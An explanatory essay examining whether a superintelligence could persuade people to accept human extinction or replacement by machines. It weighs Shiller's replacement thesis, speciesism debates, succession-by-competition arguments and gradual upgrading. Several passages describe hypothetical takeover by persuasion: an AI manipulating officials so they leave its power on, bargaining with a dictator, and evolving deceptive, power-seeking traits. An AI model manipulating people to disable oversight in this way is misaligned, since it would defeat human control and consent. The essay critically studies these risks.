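# Whether a superintelligence could argue a human into accepting human extinction or replacement

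## What is being claimed, and what would count as being persuaded

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking, including persuasion. No such system exists yet. Researchers who worry about one are mostly concerned with loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Most scenarios involve force or stealth, such as a hacked power grid, an engineered disease, or copies of the system hidden where nobody can delete them. But an AI that could out-argue every human might not need force or stealth. It could argue that machines should inherit the Earth, or that the misery in human life outweighs its value, and people might agree and accept replacement or extinction.

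The claim is that a superintelligence could argue humans into accepting their own extinction or their replacement by machines. It raises two questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether any argument for such a conclusion is sound, meaning that its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. The other is whether an argument would persuade actual people. The answers can differ because people often reject good arguments, and large crowds have accepted bad ones.

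*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) supplies most of the practical case for taking the claim seriously. Until robots are as dexterous and as common as people, an AI seeking power would have to rely on humans to act in the physical world, and on human industry for its electricity and hardware. The people who run the power stations can refuse to cooperate. If the AI had their consent, it would not have to overpower them and risk wrecking what it depends on. Consent would also undo most safeguards at once, since a safeguard such as an off switch protects people only while someone is willing to use it.

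The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) separates "active" loss of control, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, from "passive" loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. Takeover by argument would mix the two, because the AI would be working towards the outcome but humans would hand over control themselves.

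### Extinction, replacement and upgrading

People might be asked to accept extinction, replacement or upgrading. Extinction is the end of the human species, whether or not anything follows it. It would happen if everyone alive decided against having more children and the last person died of old age about a century later. Replacement is extinction, or near-extinction, in which machines take over humanity's place and resources. For example, solar farms and data centres might spread over the farmland for a few generations while the human population dwindles to one guarded valley. Upgrading means changing existing people with technology, up to the point where they may no longer count as human. A man might swap his neurons for electronic ones over twenty years, until none of the originals remain. Upgrading looks much the gentlest of the three, because nobody has to die and each step can pass for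 medicine.

An essay in Salon (2023) distinguishes terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* disappears for good, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. Complete replacement is terminal but not final, and people who hope for machine successors care a great deal about that difference.

Under some definitions, replacing humans with a superintelligence would not count as human extinction. The philosopher Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, points to Nick Bostrom's definition of humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". A superintelligence built on Earth satisfies that definition, so if it killed every human being, humanity would still exist by that definition and human extinction would not have happened. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill likewise use "human" to cover any descendants of at least comparable moral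 status, including non-biological ones. Torres observes that two people can therefore agree that we should avoid human extinction even though one is working to replace the species the other wants to save.

This gives a persuader an easy opening, because a listener who has promised to oppose "human extinction" could give way without changing any of their values, just by accepting a wider meaning of "human". *‘Humanity’*, a philosophical paper on the meaning of that term, argues that the case for preventing extinction, and the right way to go about it, often hinge on how we define humanity, and that our definition reflects what we find valuable in human beings. Someone who has worked out what they value about humans is harder to sway by redefining the word.

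### Four things "argued into it" can mean

Suppose an energy minister has the authority to cut the power to an AI's data centres but, after long talks with the AI, leaves the power on. Several different things may have happened to her.

A person who stops objecting to human extinction or replacement may have understood a sound argument and come to believe, because of it, that the outcome is acceptable. If this conviction by a sound argument happened, it would be hard to say what had gone wrong, apart from the conclusion being unwelcome. She may instead hold the same belief just as sincerely because the AI flattered her, frightened her, or fed her a careful selection of the facts. This is conviction by manipulation, meaning persuasion that gets around a person's judgement instead of informing it. A third possibility is resigned acquiescence, in which she doesn't hold the belief at all but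 stopped objecting because she concluded, after dozens of conversations, that the machines would win whatever she did.

Acting on the belief is a further result, as when the minister leaves the power on *because* she thinks humanity should make way. Being convinced does not guarantee that someone will act, since many people who think eating meat is wrong still eat it.

The line between sound argument and manipulation is hard to draw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts of manipulation into three rough groups, which treat it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Each account has problems. If manipulation is hidden influence, for example, then nagging and guilt trips do not qualify, because the victim notices them. The entry also discusses framing. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation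 more often when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% die, though the two figures report the same fact. Similarly, an AI could, without lying, describe a century without births as a peaceful completion or as the death of everyone's family line. A superintelligence would have a great deal of accurate information to choose from, and its choice of what to present may be manipulative even if everything it says is true.

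The border matters because of consent. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines the validity of a patient's consent, though they disagree about which influences are manipulative. By the same standard, a humanity that agreed to die out because an AI had manipulated it would not have given valid consent, even if it went along gladly. *Manipulation in politics* (Noggle, 2021) classes manipulation as a form of power, which seems right here because the AI would have got its way with people, though by milder means than force.

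Resigned acquiescence is the least dramatic result and perhaps the easiest to produce. Two tactics on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's list would be well suited to producing it, namely continual nagging and making someone doubt her own judgement until she relies on the manipulator's advice. Acquiescence is also easy to miss, because an opinion poll would record the weary minister as an opponent of replacement even though the minister had left the data centres' power on.

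### The chain the claim needs

For a superintelligence to displace humanity by argument, five things have to be true:

1. There is an argument for extinction or replacement that is sound, or at least looks sound.
2. The argument moves a person who hears it.
3. The belief lasts.
4. The person acts on it.
5. Enough people do the same, or the right ones do.

Communication researchers have long divided persuasion into steps like these. *Perceived communication effectiveness in implementation strategies* describes the best-known scheme, by the psychologist William McGuire, in which a message must secure exposure, attention and comprehension before it can produce attitude change, memory, decision and action. *The VERB™ Campaign Logic Model*, a planning paper for a publicity campaign, notes that some of the audience drops out at each stage. If half the listeners dropped out at each of the three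 personal steps above (being moved, staying moved, acting), one in eight would act.

The threat of takeover by argument fails if any link in the chain breaks. The AI needs an argument that at least looks good. The conviction it produces must last, because a couple persuaded for only a few days will not stay childless for twenty years. The conviction must also change what people do, and if only a few thousand people without power or influence act on it, humanity will continue. An AI that failed to persuade could still turn to bribery or force.

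Arguments for human extinction or replacement already exist. The philosopher Derek Shiller has defended replacing humans with artificial beings that have better lives, and Thomas Metzinger has imagined a benevolent superintelligence concluding that we would be better off not existing. Cruder versions circulate in public debate. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which reconstructs the reasoning of speakers on AI risk, attributes to four of them the argument that biological humans are fragile and ill suited to interstellar travel, while machines can hibernate and repair themselves, so machines can carry Earth's life and the human legacy outward even if biological humans die. That argument is still far from showing that we should let machines replace us.

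The evidence is mixed on whether an argument would move people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that current systems are already better than skilled human persuaders at changing political attitudes. For a superintelligence, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests an analogy with Go, where AI systems won with strategies that the best players could not have envisioned. The analogy is suggestive but loose, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play itself millions of times, whereas nobody can simulate a human mind deciding about extinction. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also raises the possibility that people surrounded by AI able to argue for anything would adapt by becoming more stubborn and more sceptical of arguments in general.

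How long someone must stay persuaded depends on how extinction or replacement would happen. A minister would have to believe the argument only for the afternoon it takes to give an order, while voluntary extinction would require every couple to keep declining to have children for a lifetime. So it matters how long persuasion lasts. In one experiment from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), only 36% to 42% of an AI's effect on political opinions remained a month later.

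Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that the kinds of AI conversation that shifted attitudes most were not the kinds that got the most people to sign a petition. This counts against the idea that a convinced public would act on its beliefs. It also means that an AI might get people to act as it wants without convincing them, in which case evidence that convictions fade is less reassuring than it sounds. Much of the conduct in question is simply failing to object, which takes no effort, whereas signing a petition takes some.

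Torres notes that humanity could die out through childlessness without everyone taking part, because births below the replacement rate eventually shrink a population, and a population below some minimum size lacks the genetic diversity to persist. Estimates of that minimum range from 150 to 40,000 people. But if just one in ten thousand of the world's roughly eight billion people refused, about 800,000 would remain, twenty times the highest estimate, and they would presumably raise their children to refuse as well. A superintelligence that relied on voluntary childlessness would therefore have to persuade nearly everyone, including the communities most resistant to the idea, and keep them persuaded.

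Persuading a few powerful people is a far smaller task than persuading everyone. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives the example of a dictator whom an AI persuades to further its goals in exchange for technological or political advantages. This is closer to a bargain than to an argument, and the dictator need not believe anything about the value of human life. It is also morally different, because the dictator's acceptance of human extinction would not mean that the other eight billion people had accepted it.

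### What a listener already thinks about extinction

Whether an argument for human extinction can sway someone depends on why they thought extinction would be bad. Torres's classification is the most useful here because it applies the general positions to extinction caused by a superintelligence.

Human extinction can mean Going Extinct, the process, or Being Extinct, the state that follows. Similarly, someone can dread the pain of dying but feel nothing about being dead. Nearly everyone accepts what Torres calls the consensus view, that human extinction would be bad *at least* insofar as it caused suffering or involuntary early death. People disagree about what, if anything, to add to that view.

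On an equivalence view, extinction is bad *only* insofar as it causes those harms, so its badness is just the badness of Going Extinct. A superintelligence that killed everyone would do something monstrous because of the harm to its eight billion victims. Torres, who holds this view with some qualifications, adds that the victims might suffer in a way that victims of lesser disasters do not, since nobody could comfort them with the thought that it was not the end of the world. But on the equivalence view, there would be nothing bad about humanity dying out painlessly and voluntarily. The philosopher Jan Narveson drew this conclusion, arguing that people do no wrong by choosing not to have children, so humanity has no duty to perpetuate itself.

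Holders of a further-loss view think that Being Extinct is also bad, because of what the world then lacks. Derek Parfit made the idea famous by arguing that the difference between a war that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills 100% is far greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, because only total extinction wipes out every future generation. Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people could still live on Earth over the next ten million years. Others care less about the number of people than about unfinished science, art, friendship, or the disappearance of what may be the only moral agents in the universe. On any of these versions, a murderous takeover is bad both for the killing and for the loss of the future, which may be far worse, and a voluntary dying out is still a catastrophe. Torres considers the case at issue here, in which a superintelligence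 convinces everyone that having children is wrong and people freely stop, and reports that further-loss theorists would still call it very bad. In the nineteenth century, Henry Sidgwick had already called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

Pro-extinctionists think that Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist. Some believe life is not worth living, some point to the amount of human misery, and some are concerned about the rest of the biosphere. Most still accept the consensus view, so they condemn a takeover that kills everyone, but they think things would improve once everyone was dead. One exception is the Gaia Liberation Front, which has advocated killing everyone with designer pathogens. If a superintelligence persuaded humanity to accept a gentle, voluntary end, most pro-extinctionists would consider that very good.

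So the same speech would not work on all of them. To persuade an equivalence theorist, the AI would only have to show that nobody suffers or dies early on the way to extinction and that everyone really has chosen it, not that a world without humans is good. Manipulation would undermine the second condition. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whom Torres cites, defends a version of the view on which extinction is not wrong if it has no *involuntary* negative effects on the interests of people now living. A childless old age that an AI tricked someone into is hardly voluntary, so a listener with her view would have grounds to object even if nobody died early.

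Promising a painless extinction would not persuade a further-loss theorist. The AI would have to argue that nothing of value disappears, most obviously because machine successors will carry it on. The people who think extinction worst may also be the easiest to persuade of this. Someone who counts future happiness and does not mind who has it is committed to preferring a galaxy of happy machines to a planet of moderately happy humans, if that is really the choice. The same reasoning that led them to judge the loss of the future far worse than eight billion deaths could then lead them to accept those deaths. A listener who values human singing, human jokes and the memory of the human dead has much less reason to accept replacement.

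A pro-extinctionist already accepts the goal and needs to be persuaded only that the method is decent. But the promise of successors may well put this listener off. Someone who wants humanity gone because existence is full of suffering gains nothing if the machines that replace us can suffer too, and someone who wants it gone to protect the forests will ask how much land the data centres need. The argument that existence is bad contradicts the argument that better beings should exist in our place. An AI that speaks to each listener privately could still use both, at least until the listeners told each other what they had heard.

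## The argument that better machines should take our place

People who dread human extinction because it would mean losing future happiness might accept it if machines had that happiness instead. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues for this exchange on the grounds that machines could live better lives than we do, not that they will be stronger than us or are bound to win. If we can leave behind a much better world with a modest sacrifice, Shiller argues, we have strong moral reason to do so.

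### From sparing future generations to making way for machines

Shiller starts with two assumptions. One is that we will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we wish. They could fall in love, write novels full of self-doubt and appreciate a beautiful theorem. He acknowledges that the claim that they could be conscious is controversial, and he defends it only briefly, in a footnote. If neurons control everything we do, and artificial parts can do what neurons do, then enough of those parts in the right structure would make a creature that acts as we do. It would be hard to deny that this creature also experiences things as we do, since we credit animals with experiences because their behaviour and mental processes are similar to ours.

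He also assumes that we could build machines without our flaws. Evolution shaped us for survival, not wellbeing, so we age, feel pain, want things we cannot have, and treat outsiders badly. Intelligence does not require any of this, so engineers starting from scratch could make minds that are rational, caring, good-humoured and permanently healthy.

The moral part of the argument begins with a principle most people accept, that we should not enrich ourselves if future generations would lose far more than we gain. This is harder to explain than it looks, because large policies change who is born. Suppose a government burns coal for another fifty years. People take different jobs, meet different partners and conceive at different moments, so after a few generations nearly everyone alive would not have existed without the policy. If their lives are worth living, the policy has not made any of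 them worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Most of us still think the coal policy is wrong, and Shiller calls the principle behind that judgment Future Nonmaleficence.

Shiller then argues that anyone who accepts this principle should also accept Future Beneficence, the principle that we should make later generations much better off whenever this requires a comparatively small sacrifice from us, even if it changes who will exist. One reason to accept only the ban on harming is that harming is something we do, while failing to benefit is something we merely allow, but Shiller thinks this distinction is suspect. Another is that lowering wellbeing may be worse than failing to raise it. But if our choice determines who will exist, it doesn't lower any particular person's wellbeing. We can only choose between different populations, one better off than the other, so avoiding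 the lower level of wellbeing means choosing the higher. Shiller adds that nearly every policy with long-run effects does some harm and some good, so if only the harms counted, we could hardly do anything.

This last point is weaker than it looks, because benefits might offset harms without being a reason to act by themselves. A couple may have a child knowing that she will sometimes be ill, because the good in her life will outweigh the illness, yet few people think they had a duty to have her. Someone who thinks this way can approve of policies with mixed effects and still deny that we ought to create happy beings.

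Shiller next draws a parallel with choosing a child. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu, writing about medical choices in human reproduction, holds that prospective parents should select, from the children they could have, the one who can expect the best life. Shiller extends this to the choice between human and artificial offspring, and thinks it morally irrelevant that the artificial ones would be made of silicon. The extension is more questionable than he suggests, because Savulescu asks parents only to choose among their own possible children, not to stay childless so that a happier child in another family can have the food.

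The conclusion, called the Artificial Replacement Thesis, is that once we can design artificial creatures whose lives are significantly better than ours and who use resources more efficiently, we should engineer human extinction and devote the resources to them.

Shiller limits his proposal in ways that a persuasive AI might leave out. He does not defend forcing the change on people who oppose it, and he does not ask anyone to commit suicide. Humanity would give way over a generation, or dwindle as each generation had fewer children than the last. Nobody would lose the right to have children. He claims only that replacing ourselves would be the good and decent thing to do as a species, and does not say that staying would be wrong.

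Shiller answers three objections. The first is that imperfection is part of a good life, since nobody can achieve much without a real chance of failing. He partly agrees, but he thinks it very unlikely that evolution happened to give us the ideal amount of misery, and if some failure is good for a life, engineers can build it in. They could make machines with gambling problems, or machines that look for romantic love and mostly fail to find it. The second objection is that we should perfect humans rather than replace them. Shiller replies that starting afresh is probably easier than repairing our existing design, and that perfected humans would still need food and land that could support more machines. The third is that humans add to the world's diversity, as gorillas and blue whales do. He answers that engineers could produce far more variety than exists among humans, and that a few small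 human communities would be enough to preserve the species.

In a footnote, Shiller goes further and considers it about as plausible that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth, since wild animals suffer so much and artificial creatures would make better use of the resources. This is hard to reconcile with his answer about diversity, where he counts it in the machines' favour that they could return much of the Earth to its natural state. It also shows that the argument applies to any creature, human or not, whose share of the resources would support a better life in a machine.

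Shiller says readers may take the whole paper as a reductio, an argument whose unacceptable conclusion discredits its assumptions. He sees three natural ways to disagree. Readers could deny that we can make artificial minds, or that we could ever know we had. He finds this reasonable but precarious, because it leaves the moral question open and a better understanding of minds might settle the factual one. They could insist that our value is irreplaceable, but they would then have to explain why, and he thinks "because we are natural" is an ad hoc answer. Or they could deny that we owe future generations much, which he calls an extreme view with few adherents.

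Shiller's claim that the last humans would lose little is also open to dispute. He imagines them living comfortably, with each other and their artificial progeny for company, but people can lose more than comfort. A woman who teaches her grandchildren a dying language, or plants oaks that will take a century to mature, does it partly for the people who will come later. Machines might make good heirs to the language and the oaks, but she and Shiller disagree about whether they would, so he cannot assume it when he says that she would lose little.

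### Adding up the welfare

An invented example shows how the argument works in numbers. Suppose the same resources can support either 10 billion humans, each with a welfare of 6, or 40 billion machines, each with a welfare of 9 if they are conscious and 0 if they are not. The humans' total is 60 billion and the conscious machines' total is 360 billion. If *p* is the chance that the machines are conscious, replacement has the higher expected total when

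*p* × 360 billion > 60 billion, which means *p* > 1/6.

On these figures, someone who thinks there is only a 20% chance that the machines are conscious should still choose replacement. The table varies the assumptions, and all its figures are also invented.

| Machines the resources support | Average welfare if conscious | Total if conscious | Chance of consciousness needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 9 | 90 billion | 2 in 3 |
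| 40 billion | 9 | 360 billion | 1 in 6 |
| 400 billion | 9 | 3,600 billion | 1 in 60 |
| 40 billion, with a 30% chance that their lives are miserable (−9) | 3.6 | 144 billion | 5 in 12 |

The argument depends much more on the number of machines than on their better lives. Raising welfare from 6 to 9 multiplies the total by only one and a half, so with equal numbers we would have to be fairly confident that the machines were conscious before favoring replacement. An AI arguing for replacement would therefore not need new evidence of machine consciousness. It could describe more efficient hardware that would run more machines, and a listener who accepted the arithmetic would have to accept replacement at an ever smaller probability that the machines were conscious.

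The number of beings matters only if we should add up welfare across lives, so that enough extra beings can outweigh anything. Shiller leaves open whether we have reason to create as many well-off beings as possible or only to make sure that whoever exists is well off. On the second view, the comparison is 9 against 6 however many machines there are, and the chance has to be above 2 in 3.

The bottom row shows the result if Shiller's second assumption is doubtful. If conscious machines were as likely to be miserable as happy, their average welfare would be zero, and no number of them would make replacement worthwhile. The calculation also assumes that humans and machines must compete for one fixed stock of resources. They might on Earth, but the Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so machines able to live in space would gain almost nothing by taking our share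 as well.

Many people would refuse to settle the question by adding up happiness. Most of us think that a surgeon may not kill one patient and use his organs to save five others. If people alive now have rights like this, a larger total of future happiness does not override them. Shiller's principle applies only where we lose *comparatively* little, but if the benefit is big enough, even eight billion deaths are a comparatively small loss, so only a firm right against being killed can support his ban on force. Once he grants people that right, he has to explain why they don't have others that the total cannot override, such as a right to a share of land on which to raise a family.

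A view that puts consent first also keeps the sum from settling the question, but it would permit humanity to die out if everyone affected freely agreed. The machines' 360 billion might be a reason to agree, but it could not replace the consent of anyone who refused.

The deepest disagreement is about why welfare matters. On a person-affecting view, only effects on particular people count, because happiness is good *for* whoever has it. If we never build a machine, nobody is deprived of the happiness it would have had. The 360 billion therefore doesn't count, but the harm to existing people does. This view is attractive, and it explains why most of us feel no guilt about not bringing billions more people into existence. But it also implies that the coal policy wronged none of the people it brought into being, so we need some other account of why the policy was wrong. A common compromise is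 that we have strong reason not to create bad lives and little or no reason to create good ones. Shiller would object that this treats harms and benefits differently without a good explanation. Still, many people may find that difference easier to accept than a duty to die out.

### Whether preferring humans is a prejudice

Advocates of replacement often accuse their opponents of bias. Soares and Yudkowsky, in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, quote a New York Times report in which Google's co-founder Larry Page calls Elon Musk a "specieist" for worrying that machines would destroy humanity. Philosophers model the word "speciesism" on "racism" and "sexism" to make the point that species, like skin colour, has no bearing on how much someone's interests should count.

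If favoring humans over machines is a prejudice like racism, then a machine's pain matters as much as an equal pain of ours. That would not mean humans should be replaced, just as rejecting racism does not imply that one race should die out to make room for a happier one. Equal consideration protects everyone who has interests, including humans. The case for replacement still depends on adding up welfare, with all the assumptions that involves.

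The philosopher Bernard Williams, in *The Human Prejudice* (2008), rejects the accusation of speciesism. He argues that people can favour humans because humans matter more *to us*, without believing that humans matter more to the universe, since nothing matters to the universe. When we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send help without asking about their intelligence, because "it's a human being" is reason enough. Racists and sexists, once challenged, could not stop at "he's black" or "she's a woman" and had to invent further, false reasons, such as claims about intellectual weakness. Critics of speciesism propose rationality or self-awareness as better grounds for concern, but if we ask why those qualities should count, the answer is that we care about them, just as we care about human beings.

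Williams then imagines aliens who are benevolent, fair-minded and better informed than we are. They conclude that human prejudices are beyond reform and that this part of the universe will never improve until someone removes us. People who have renounced every specifically human loyalty could not confidently refuse, because their reluctance might be one more self-serving prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left is which side you are on. A superintelligence arguing for our replacement would be in much the same position as his aliens, and it might know much more about what moves us.

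In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) defends Williams and reports how his critics answered. Peter Singer, the philosopher Williams mainly had in mind, says that we should be on the side that does what is right. Singer finds it far-fetched that a fair judge could see no alternative to removing us, but he thinks we should accept removal if it were the only way to avoid far greater injustice and misery. Savulescu says that we might have reason to create vastly superior lives instead of continuing the human line, though he allows that self-interest could justify resisting. Grau objects that this doesn't address Williams's question, which was whether someone who recognises only universal moral principles could have a *moral* reason to resist.

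Savulescu mainly objects that species membership is arbitrary, because it comes down to chromosomes or the ability to interbreed. He asks us to imagine discovering that half of the people around us are based on silicon. We probably wouldn't mind much, so he concludes that species does not matter to us. Grau replies that we care about the everyday idea of a human being, which is much older than genetics and would include our silicon neighbours. This seems right, but it gives Williams's defenders less than they may want, because if silicon neighbours can be human in the sense that matters, then perhaps some machines could be too. The neighbours would presumably count as human because they had lived among us all along, which would not be true of a newly built population of successors.

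Williams is less convincing when he attacks the idea of an impartial observer who takes in everyone's suffering. He says that anyone who really took it all in would want to annihilate the planet. Singer replies that such an observer would take in the world's happiness as well. Grau answers on Williams's behalf that no sane mind could find much consolation in the pleasures while feeling all the pain. But if no mind could bear so much pain at once, that is because minds are limited, and the lives themselves could still be worth living.

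Loyalty to one's species also has limits, and Williams concedes that group loyalties often come with lies and violence. A father may buy his own daughter a bicycle instead of sending the money to a stranger's child, but he may not steal the stranger's food. Declining to build successors looks much more like buying the bicycle, since it takes nothing from anyone who exists. But once conscious machines did exist, their not being human would be a poor excuse for mistreating them.

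### Children and the winning side

A warmer version of the argument presents the machines as our children. Hans Moravec, an early advocate of artificial successors, called his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Shiller writes of artificial "progeny", a comparison that helps his case because parents ordinarily hope their children will outlive them and do better than they did. Someone who feels that way about a machine might see human extinction as stepping aside for the next generation.

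Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains AI by reward. In remarks that Soares and Yudkowsky quote, he imagines AIs taking over and killing us all, and asks whether that would be so bad, given that we succeeded many predecessors. He thinks it "kind of arrogant" to expect our own form to last forever.

We can accept that humans will not be the final form of intelligent life without accepting that anyone may kill the humans alive now. Williams notes that other hominid species disappeared "probably with our assistance", which is a poor example to follow. If machines really were our children, we would owe them care and a good start in life, and we would have a good reason not to enslave them. But adopting a brilliant child gives parents no reason to stop having other children, let alone to give up their home and starve. Similarly, calling machines our children gives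 humans no reason to make way for them.

Building something also doesn't make it a child in the sense that matters. Parents usually spend years shaping a child's character, in a society with long experience of raising children, and the child inherits much of its emotional makeup from them. A company that trains a system to sell advertising has done little of this. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) suggests that some AIs may take on human traits because those traits appeal to our compassion, and that governments might respond by granting them a right not to be switched off. If so, the systems that seem most like our children might also benefit most from the resemblance.

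People who are unmoved by these arguments may still conclude that succession is coming whatever they do. The strongest reason to think so is competition. Hendrycks describes companies and governments delegating more and more decisions to AI because it is cheaper and faster, and because those who refuse lose to rivals who delegate. Selection then acts on the AIs too. An agent instructed not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one instructed not to break it, so it will tend to do better and spread further. Many generations of AI could pass in minutes, and the designers' intentions could soon matter little.

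Even if all of this is true, it does not show that succession would be good or that we should help bring it about. Murder is wrong even though everyone dies eventually. Hendrycks does not think the outcome is fixed, and he proposes countermeasures, including careful design of AIs' motivations, constraints on their actions and institutions that reward cooperation. The process he describes depends on human decisions to delegate, so persuading people that it is unstoppable would make it harder to stop.

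Hendrycks's argument also seriously weakens the case for replacement. When Page told Musk that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and that the best would win, "best" could only mean best at competing. Shiller's successors are best in a different sense, because they have the best lives. Hendrycks argues that the agents that spread most successfully would tend to be deceptive, hungry for power and indifferent to others, which gives us reason to doubt that they would also be best in Shiller's sense. It is hard to believe both that machines will win because competition selects the winners and that the winners will be kind and happy because we designed them with care.

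### Which successors would arrive

Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça more cautiously suggest preparing artificial successors as insurance, for use only if runaway climate change, an uncontrollable pandemic or some other catastrophe wipes out humanity. Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, is sympathetic to the idea but sceptical. He grants that having no plan for the worst case may be irresponsible, but worries that the effort would be better spent on preventing extinction.

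Under the invented sum, insurance is far easier to defend than replacement. The successors' welfare no longer has to exceed 60 billion units of human welfare, because the humans would already be gone and the alternative would be nothing. Even a small chance that the machines were conscious and happy would be worth something. But this also means the proposal gives nobody a reason to make way while humanity still exists. A listener who agreed to the insurance would have to watch for an AI that later argued that the catastrophe was now certain and the machines should take over.

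Creating successors as insurance against human extinction would also be least reliable when the threat is AI itself. A rogue superintelligence, one that had escaped human control, could interfere with the plan, and Erler cites Nick Bostrom's argument that it would probably want the computing power for its own purposes. Lavazza and Vilaça reply that a network of successors might already be in place and able to resist. Erler points out that in that case we would have solved the problem of building safe and powerful AI, and the same network could presumably have saved the humans.

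Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest that the rogue superintelligence might itself be a tolerable successor. Erler thinks this unlikely. In the standard scenarios, the system is a very effective tool, probably unconscious, that pursues a goal we gave it in a way we did not foresee. For instance, it might give everyone cancer to find a cure as fast as possible. Nobody designed such a system to have a life worth living, so there is little reason to expect it to have one.

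Some philosophers think that knowledge, achievement or the satisfaction of desires can be good for someone even without any experience of them. On that view, the existence of successors could be worth something even if they weren't conscious. Erler thinks few people would want extra years of life in a state like sleepwalking, unaware of everything, even if they wrote superbly or played brilliant chess the whole time. He also imagines a world run by descendants of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which advance science and culture ever further without being conscious, and he doubts that such a world would have much value. If he is right, successors may have to be conscious for their existence to be worth anything.

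Evidence that machines are conscious will be hard to collect. We infer that other people and animals are conscious partly from behaviour that nobody trained them to copy from us. An AI that has learned from human writing can describe an inner life whether or not it has one, and an AI trying to replace us would have a motive to do so. If we kept humans around, somebody could later correct a mistake about machine consciousness, but if we replaced ourselves with machines that weren't conscious, nobody would be left to discover the mistake.

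Soares and Yudkowsky take these doubts furthest, though they want conscious machines to exist. They say that they care about the welfare of all minds, including those with no human features, and that humanity should build superintelligence someday, but they object to building it soon. They argue that a superintelligence built in a rush may not be conscious, and that even if it were, it would probably not want to fill the universe with flourishing minds. Soares illustrates this with a parable in which an AI burns every human and every alien child it can reach, then fills galaxy after galaxy with elaborate puppet shows that nobody is there to watch.

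They therefore answer that the speciesism charge offers a false choice. We can care about machine minds without giving up humans, because the same policy serves both. If we hold off until we understand what we are doing, the people alive now survive, and any machines we eventually build are more likely to have good lives. They think most possible minds do not value variety, so someone who does should be especially reluctant to hand the universe to the first superintelligence.

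Much of this rests on a prediction that Soares and Yudkowsky hold with more confidence than most. If a well-understood superintelligence turned out to be both conscious and generous, their point about empty galaxies would no longer hold. Their objection to killing people would still apply, and sharing would still be possible. If an AI told us we had to go so that kinder minds could flourish, that would be some evidence that it was not one of them, because a generous superintelligence would have little reason to insist on our absence.

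### Who could decide

Even if successors would be better, it is hard to see who would have the authority to decide that humanity should make way for them. A company cannot agree to extinction on its customers' behalf, and a government's authority comes from people who expect it to protect them. A worldwide referendum would be fairer, but the losers would not have the usual chance to persuade enough people to reverse the result later. The majority's wish to die out also does not seem to give it any claim over the land and electricity of those who want to stay.

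Shiller avoids part of this problem by leaving each person free to have children. If everyone separately and freely chose not to, nobody would have exercised authority over anybody else. But his thesis also requires us to direct resources to machines, which is a collective decision. Suppose that half of a country's people embrace replacement and vote to turn its farmland over to solar panels and data centres. The other half keep their right to have children, but feeding them costs more each year. Some would stay childless because they couldn't afford the food, yet a census would count them among those who had made way voluntarily.

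## The argument that upgrading humans loses nothing

Plenty of people who would never make way for a machine would gladly take a pill for a better memory. The argument from upgrading begins with the pill and ends with a world that has no humans in it:

1. Each small enhancement makes a person's life better, so she has reason to welcome it.
2. Each one leaves her in existence.
3. So she has reason to welcome a long series of enhancements, even if what comes out at the end is no longer human.

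In a hypothetical case, a retired piano teacher gets an implant that restores her hearing and another that helps her remember names. Later implants sharpen her concentration, remove her need for sleep and replace failing brain tissue. After a hundred upgrades over two centuries, she runs on silicon, thinks a thousand times faster than she used to and finds music unbearably slow. She hasn't thought about her pupils for decades. No one ever held a funeral for her, and she agreed to every upgrade.

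Transhumanists, who want to use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology, call beings like this posthumans. *Weak transhumanism* (Brennan 2023) defends a version of the argument that runs over many generations. A society would adopt a moderate enhancement that takes people to the edge of present human ability or just past it. Once that became normal, it would adopt another. Eventually a step would produce people far beyond us, though they would seem only slightly improved to their own parents.

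The upgrading argument can persuade people who reject outright replacement. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) imagines someone instantly and painlessly killing everyone alive and replacing them with six billion very similar people. He thinks we should strongly resist this because human beings are not disposable, but he also hopes that as many of us as possible will become posthuman. Upgrading can also appeal to people who disagree about why extinction is bad. Nobody suffers or dies early, which satisfies the equivalence view, and someone remains to carry on whatever was valuable, which may satisfy the further-loss view. Shiller replies that building new minds is easier than perfecting old ones, but that gives the piano teacher no reason to turn down an implant that works.

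### What is left after a hundred steps

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. Taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, but taking enough grains does not. Brennan discusses this puzzle because it seems to make "radical enhancement" too vague to talk about, and replies that we can recognise a heap without knowing which grain made it one. The same reply works against the argument from upgrading. We can think that the piano teacher was no longer human, or no longer herself, by the end of her upgrades without being able to name the step at which that happened.

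Whether she had stopped being herself depends on what it takes for a person to survive. Derek Parfit denied that the question "will that be me?" always has a definite answer, as most of us assume it does. In *Personal identity* (Parfit, 1971), he argues that identity is all-or-nothing only in its logic, and is a matter of degree in its nature. Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, explains the idea by comparing people with nations. Whether England was the same nation before and after 1066 depends on how much continuity of population, territory and culture we demand, and once we know all about those, there is nothing further to find out.

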